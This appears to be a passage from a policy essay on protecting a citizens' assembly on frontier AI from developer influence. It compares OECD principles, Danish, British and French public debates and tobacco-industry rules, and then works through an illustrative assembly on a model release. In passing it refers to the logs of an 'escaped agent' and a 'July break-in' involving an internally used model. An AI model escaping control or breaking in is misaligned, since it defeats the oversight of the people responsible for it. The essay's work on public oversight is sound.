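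A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, supported by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its first subject was climate change. Patel and Wilson, who were both working to set up the assembly, wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that it planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. They intended to design its work on AI with social movements, academics, the media and the main "power holders" in technology companies and government, which would have given developers a say in the agenda. It is unclear whether those deliberations have started.

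## Design features that protect independent deliberation

The Global Citizens' Assembly intended to let technology companies help design its work on AI. A convener that needs companies' knowledge but does not want them to steer the result can use several safeguards. Governments have tried most of these in disputes about genetically modified crops, nanotechnology, nuclear power and tobacco.

### The OECD's checklist

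The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* can serve as a checklist. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, drew its eleven principles from close to 300 cases in which public authorities brought together a cross-section of people for at least a day. Each principle helps to protect at least one of the seven lines of independence, although none mentions AI developers.

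| Principle | Main requirement | Line it helps to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A neutral question in plain language about a definite public problem | Agenda |
| Accountability | A public promise to respond or act, followed by progress reports | Effect |
| Transparency | Publication of the design, the evidence and the source of funding | Money; evidence |
| Representativeness | Random selection, balanced to match the population | Membership and staff |
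| Inclusiveness | Pay, expenses and help with the care of children or older relatives | Membership and staff |
| Information | A wide range of evidence, and speakers whom members can question and partly choose | Evidence |
| Group deliberation | Skilled facilitators, and a chance for everyone to speak | Medium |
| Time | At least four full days in person, unless organisers can justify fewer | Evidence |
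| Integrity | Organisers at arm's length from the authority, with the final say on procedure | Convening; membership and staff |
| Privacy | Protection of members from harassment, bribes and lobbying | Membership and staff |
| Evaluation | An anonymous review by members and sometimes an independent one | All of them, afterwards |

The list has gaps when the subject is a powerful industry. It requires organisers to disclose their funding but still allows developers to provide it. Members may question speakers, but nobody has to attend or hand over documents. The authority must respond "in a timely manner", but the list sets no deadline.

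### Four precedents

The Danish Board of Technology was a public body that advised on new technologies. It held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes how 12 to 16 citizens spent two weekends preparing for each conference, which ended in a joint document for politicians and the public. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, Parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme.

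Britain's 2003 "GM Nation?" debate was about whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, estimate that 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings in six weeks. The organisers also collected 36,553 questionnaires, largely from people who had chosen to take part. As a check, they recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population to meet twice in ten small groups.

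The debate gave the impression that the public was overwhelmingly against GM crops, but a survey immediately afterwards found milder views. Ipsos' *GM Food* reported that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% took neither side. The official evaluators also concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

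A 1995 law created France's national commission for public debate, the CNDP. The commission organises debates on large projects such as railways, ports and power stations, and gives no opinion on them. It had much more trouble with a debate on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, which ran from October 2009 to February 2010. The organisers planned 17 public meetings and hoped for 10,000 to 15,000 people. Only 3,216 came, and fewer than ten real exchanges took place, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s’engage*.

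Protesters disrupted several meetings. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of opponents, called the meetings a promotional tour for nanotechnology and claimed the commission had cancelled half of them. When protesters stopped a meeting, the organisers moved the speakers to another room and broadcast the discussion online, which led to complaints about a debate without a public. *La balle dans le camp de l'État*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that the commission's president insisted the debate had taken place and did not blame the low attendance on the protests alone.

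The tobacco precedent is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. Under the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public whenever possible. They should also reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with the companies.

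### Money that donors cannot direct

A levy would prevent a developer from cutting off funding to a forum it dislikes. The law would require every large developer to contribute to a fund, whose trustees would decide which forums to support. The tobacco guidelines allow this kind of payment, since they advise governments to refuse the tobacco industry's contributions except for legal settlements and payments required by law or by a binding agreement.

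In France, the owner of a project under public debate pays most of the debate's cost. A typical debate cost the owner about €1 million and the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) about €60,000, according to the CNDP's *Rapport d'activité 2009 ⁄ 2010* (2010). The commission pays the people who run the debate and orders any extra expert studies, so the owner cannot reward or punish them by changing their fees.

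Public funding also gives governments power over a forum. British ministers initially budgeted £250,000 for the GM Nation? debate. Hagan reported in *UK extends GM crops debate deadline* that they doubled this and allowed three more months after eleven advisers attacked the government's commitment to the debate. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until 2003, called the funding "parsimonious" in an Open University programme and thought the government did not want too many people to take part. The Danish government dissolved the Board of Technology in 2011, though Participedia reports that a private foundation has continued its work.

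If a levy takes a percentage of developers' revenue, the fund's trustees have a reason to want developers to sell more. Parliament could avoid this by setting a fixed sum for several years at a time, which would also make it harder for a minister to cut a forum's funding after an unwelcome report. However, some money would be wasted in years when there is little to debate.

### A convener with a legal mandate

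If a developer or minister decides whether a debate takes place, they can prevent it or delay it until it no longer matters. In France, the owners of projects above certain thresholds must refer them to the commission, which decides whether to hold a debate. The commission made 19 such decisions in 2009 and spent about €1.4 million that year, excluding what project owners paid.

The French commission had 21 members at the time, including national and local politicians, judges, environmentalists and consumer representatives. Several bodies nominated them, and they served for five years or for as long as they held their elected office. A company would have had to win over many of them to control it.

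This protection was weaker in the nanotechnology debate because seven ministries had requested the debate and the state had already made some of the decisions. The Minatec research centre in Grenoble already existed, and the government had launched a national research plan called Nano-Innov. The commission's president, Philippe Deslandes, wrote that the essential question of whether to develop the technology therefore seemed out of date or settled. He cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions, under which the public should take part while all options are still open.

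A convener for frontier AI would need the power to start a debate without a minister's request. A law could list the events that trigger one, such as a serious incident or an application to release a model with dangerous abilities. Parliament could still repeal the law, as the end of the Danish board shows, but it would have to do so openly.

### An agenda that participants can change

Developers' own consultations have mostly left out the largest questions, as Claudia Chwalisz also complains in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. The direct remedy is to let members amend the agenda. The Open University explains that lay members of a consensus conference help to frame the questions they put to experts.

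The organisers of GM Nation? tried to give the public this role before the main debate. In November 2002 they held nine workshops of about three hours, each with 16 to 20 participants. Eight of the workshops were for people who had not been active on the issue. The workshops were supposed to show how ordinary people understood the subject, so that the organisers could design the debate around the public's concerns.

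The government, however, held separate reviews of the science and economics of GM crops. According to the Liberal Democrats' *GM PUBLIC DEBATE WAS A FIG LEAF* (2003), the public debate ended before either review had reported or the results of the government's crop trials were available. The party was in opposition and had a reason to criticise, but its point about timing matters because people who choose their own questions may still have to answer them without the relevant evidence.

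An open agenda can also become too broad. Deslandes thought that "nanotechnology" covered too many subjects and meant little to most people, so those who came wanted information more than debate. He recommended narrower topics and an information campaign beforehand. An AI assembly could reduce the problem by starting with one decision that somebody has to make. Members could then add any question that affects it, which might take an extra day.

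### Balanced evidence and cross-examination

A balanced board stops one side from choosing all the evidence. The steering board of GM Nation? included supporters, opponents and agnostics, according to the New Statesman (2003), and this mix protected it from control by GM companies. However, the environment ministry's head of communications also sat on the board, and Baroness Miller objected to the word "independent" in the House of Lords for that reason (Hansard, 2003).

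Members also need a way to correct the board's choices. Danish lay panels chose their own experts, and the OECD recommends that citizens choose some of the speakers. In France, a debate about a new nuclear reactor at Penly led to a request for an additional study of other energy policies, and the commission arranged one. The commission spent only about €22,000 on expert studies in 2009, though it budgeted €200,000 for 2010.

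Balance can mislead if a board gives a fringe opinion as much time as a well-supported one. Cross-examination helps, because members can ask each witness what evidence would change their mind and have an opponent reply immediately. It works less well when witnesses disagree about values. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a May 2003 Danish conference on using economics in environmental policy. Some economists defended cost-benefit analysis as a rational way to make decisions, while its critics thought it immoral to put a price on nature.

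The Danish panel recommended that politicians recognise that the environment has value beyond economic calculation. No expert could have proved this right or wrong. An AI assembly would face the same difficulty if one witness measured a model's benefits in money and another refused to weigh money against any risk to human survival. Members would need time to discuss the disagreement after the experts had left.

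### Documents and employees who speak

A balanced set of witnesses is of limited use if they all depend on what a developer has published. The French commission is supposed to publish all available studies of a project, and participants are entitled to precise answers or an explanation of why an answer is incomplete. The tobacco guidelines, which go further on penalties, recommend that governments require companies to report regularly on their activities, including lobbying and political donations, and punish them for false information.

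A convener on frontier AI would need the power to demand records, such as the logs of an escaped agent, because sworn testimony like New York's is hard to check without them. This power is hard to use because a developer can challenge each demand in court or deliver more material than a small staff can read. The convener should therefore have its own investigators and demand specific records.

Employees can tell investigators which records to ask for. The WHO guidelines recommend protection for whistleblowers, but only in governments' staff rules. An AI law would have to cover people who work for developers. It could void any contract term that forbids them to speak to the forum, let them give evidence in private, and entitle them to compensation if the company retaliates. An angry former employee may exaggerate, which is another reason to check testimony against documents.

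### Declared interests and exclusion rules

The tobacco guidelines contain detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Applicants for relevant public posts should declare past work for the industry, and officials should declare and sell any direct financial interest in it. Those who plan to take a job with a tobacco company soon after leaving office should tell their institution. Nobody employed by the industry should sit on a government body that sets tobacco or health policy.

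The campaign group Corporate Accountability (2015) considered Kosovo's law the most extensive version of these rules at the time. Kosovo banned donations from tobacco companies and partnerships with them, and required the companies to disclose information about their activities. Fooks, Smith and colleagues assessed how far governments had adopted the guidelines and noted that countries vary considerably in how fully they carry out the treaty.

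An AI assembly should apply its strictest rules to organisers and the people who choose the evidence, because they influence everyone else. A convener could exclude anyone who works for a developer, owns its shares directly or has a job offer from one. It could require others to declare weaker ties, such as a pension fund with technology shares or a university grant of computing power.

Excluding everyone with even a weak tie to an AI developer would leave few specialists, and even the FDA's narrower rules reduced the expertise on its drug committees. Requiring experts to disclose their ties keeps the expertise but is a weaker safeguard, because assembly members may not know how much to discount what a professor with a developer-funded grant says.

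### Open records with narrow exceptions

Outsiders can notice what a summary has left out if they can compare it with the full record. The French commission publishes transcripts of its meetings, the project owner's file, and short position papers from interested groups. The nanotechnology debate was poorly attended but produced 51 of these papers, so its record was still useful. The OECD recommends publishing all briefing materials and recordings of expert speakers, but keeping small-group discussions private so that members can speak freely. It also gives members the final say over the wording of their recommendations.

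Some evidence about frontier AI would be dangerous to publish, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. The tobacco guidelines exempt legally protected trade secrets. A similar exemption could let AI developers withhold most of the useful evidence, because they can describe almost any detail of training as a trade secret. A convener could instead allow a deletion only if an independent specialist agrees that publication would help someone cause serious harm. A developer could show members other confidential material in a closed session, and the public record would state what kind of material it was and who approved the secrecy.

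Someone has to inspect each deletion, which takes time and money. The specialist may also be too cautious, because people would blame them for a leak that led to an attack but would seldom notice an unnecessary deletion. A second specialist could review disputed cases.

### A written answer by a deadline

An authority that has a duty to answer a forum cannot ignore it without explanation. In France, a project's owner must publish its decision on whether to continue, with any main changes, within three months of the commission publishing its assessment of the debate. Since a law of July 2010, the owner must also state what it will do in response to the lessons of the debate. The owner can still proceed without changing the project, but its published decision will show this.

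The British government promised to respond publicly to the GM Nation? public debate, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. But the Open University reports that the debate had no clear or agreed link to government policy, which made participants cynical. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called the debate innovative, but a UK Parliament briefing says the committee thought it "an opportunity missed" overall, partly because the government limited its time and money.

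A deadline is easy to set, but an authority can meet it with a vague reply. Even a strong promise may not be kept, as members of the French climate convention found. A better rule would require the authority to answer each recommendation separately, give reasons for any rejection, and report on its progress a year later. Members could also meet again to question the minister. The forum's advice would still not be binding. *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) reports a survey of Danish members of parliament and concludes that public participation should assist decision-making without replacing it.

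### Exclude developers, question them or give them seats

The hardest choice is how much to involve developers in the deliberation. Excluding them entirely would remove much of their influence, but also most of the people who know the systems.

| Arrangement | What developers may do | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Supply information that the law requires | Least influence over members | Nobody present can correct a technical mistake |
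| Witness status | Give evidence and answer questions | Members get the knowledge, and developers get no vote | Evasive or rehearsed answers |
| Equal membership | Help to set the agenda, deliberate and vote | Early warning of unworkable rules | Developers can weaken or block conclusions |

The WHO guidelines justify excluding the tobacco industry almost entirely by citing a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and researchers can study smokers without the manufacturers' help. Frontier AI fits this description less well because the same model may help one person find a medicine and another break into a hospital's computers, and the developer holds the best evidence of how the model behaved in training.

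Tobacco-style rules would also exclude some proposals that critics of the industry might like. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should not accept legislation that the industry has drafted or helped to draft. Applied to AI, this rule could stop legislators from adopting Amodei's proposals for audits and speed limits, even if they agreed with them. The guidelines' ban on unenforceable agreements looks wiser. It would have kept the US government from signing the White House accord, leaving it to either pass a law or do nothing.

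*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, supports equal membership, proposing a seat at the table for all stakeholders. Its main aim is to bring ordinary people into decisions that officials usually make. But companies are also stakeholders, and a developer that helped write a rule might comply more willingly.

Equal seats do not give participants equal knowledge or staff. A nurse who joins an assembly for four weekends would be deliberating beside someone whose full-time job is AI policy. Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI despite the promise of equal numbers on its board. Mixed membership is safer in a body that only organises debates. The law of July 2010 gave business two of the 25 seats on the French commission, but the commission cannot take a position on a project.

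For a decision about releasing a model, treating the developer as a witness is the best of the three options. Members can learn what the developer knows without giving it a vote on a question that affects its income. This is close to the tobacco rules, which also allow necessary contact and favour public hearings. Witnesses can still evade questions, so members also need documents, investigators and former employees.

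Keeping companies out would not satisfy every critic. The protesters who disrupted the French nanotechnology debate opposed a public commission and distrusted the state's plans as well as the industry's.

### A worked example: whether to release a model

Suppose a country's law requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. A developer applies for permission, which automatically triggers a citizens' assembly of 100 people. The figures in this example are illustrative.

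*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats deciding how much risk to accept and deciding whether to deploy a system as separate parts of evaluating risk. The assembly follows the same order, with members first deciding what any developer must prove before releasing a model of this kind, and then whether this developer has proved it. They vote on the standard before seeing the model's test results so that they cannot adjust the standard to fit the model.

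The convener writes to 20,000 people at random, and 600 volunteer. It selects 100 who match the population by age, sex, education and region, and by whether they want AI development to go faster or slower. If a national survey finds that 50% want it slower, 15% want it faster and 35% have no preference, the convener selects members in the same proportions. This reduces the bias that GM Nation? suffered by relying on people who came forward themselves.

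| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The convener recruits members. The developer has two weeks to hand over documents, and investigators start reading them. |
| 5 | First weekend: members learn how the model works, amend the agenda and ask for more witnesses. |
| 7 | Second weekend: members hear about benefits and dangers, then vote on the standard of proof. |
| 9 | Third weekend: members question the developer, its critics and the investigators about this model. |
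| 11 | Fourth weekend: members write their recommendations and vote. |
| 12 | The convener publishes the report. |
| 16 | The regulator must have answered each recommendation in writing. |

Members meet in person for eight days, twice the OECD's minimum. The budget is as follows.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 20,000 letters and the selection of members | €60,000 |
| Members' pay | 100 people × 8 days × €150 | €120,000 |
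| Travel, hotels and family care | 100 people × 4 weekends × €400 | €160,000 |
| Venue, recording and publication | Fixed sum | €180,000 |
| Facilitators | 12 people × 10 days × €600 | €72,000 |
| Organisers | 5 people × 5 months × €6,000 | €150,000 |
| Technical investigators | 5 people × 10 weeks × €4,000 | €200,000 |
| Lawyers and a secure document room | Fixed sum | €100,000 |
| Witnesses with no employer to pay them | Fixed sum | €40,000 |
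| Independent evaluation | Fixed sum | €50,000 |
| Reserve | About a tenth of the other costs | €118,000 |
| Total | | €1,250,000 |

The assembly costs about €1.25 million, slightly more than a typical French debate cost in 2010, not adjusted for inflation. A levy fund pays for it. If the country's five largest developers have a combined revenue of €5 billion a year there, the assembly costs 0.025% of that.

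Delaying a model's release costs far more than running the assembly. If the model would earn €1 million a day in the country, a 16-week wait would cost the developer up to €112 million in sales, about 90 times the assembly's budget. Some of that wait would happen anyway while the regulator tested the model. People who could have used the model would also lose its benefits during the delay. The regulator should therefore call an assembly only for the first model of a kind, and apply the same standard to later ones until important new evidence appears.

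The evidence rules are as follows:

- A board of nine specialists oversees the evidence. Three have publicly favoured fast releases, three have opposed them and three have taken no side. None works for a developer or owns shares in one.
- The developer names six of the 24 witnesses, its critics name six, the board names six and the members name six.
- Witnesses submit their main claims in writing a week ahead. Investigators mark each one as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check.
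- Members ask the questions, and a lawyer who works for the assembly follows up when a witness avoids one.
- The developer may ask to delete hazardous details from the public record, but an independent specialist decides.

The developer has to supply its test results and incident logs, and send the engineers the convener names. It may submit written corrections of factual mistakes, which the convener publishes. Its staff do not attend the small-group discussions, see the draft report or vote.

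The assembly could not stop the developer from releasing the model in another country. A decision about release also would not cover a model the developer uses only internally, like the one behind the July break-in. Members could add internal use to the agenda on the first weekend, but the regulator could act on their advice only if the law gave it power over unreleased models.

Suppose, at the end, 64 members recommend release after further tests, 24 want the regulator to refuse permission, and 12 want immediate release. The report gives all three figures and each group's reasons. The regulator may still allow immediate release, but it must explain in writing, within four weeks, why it disagrees with 88 of the 100 members.
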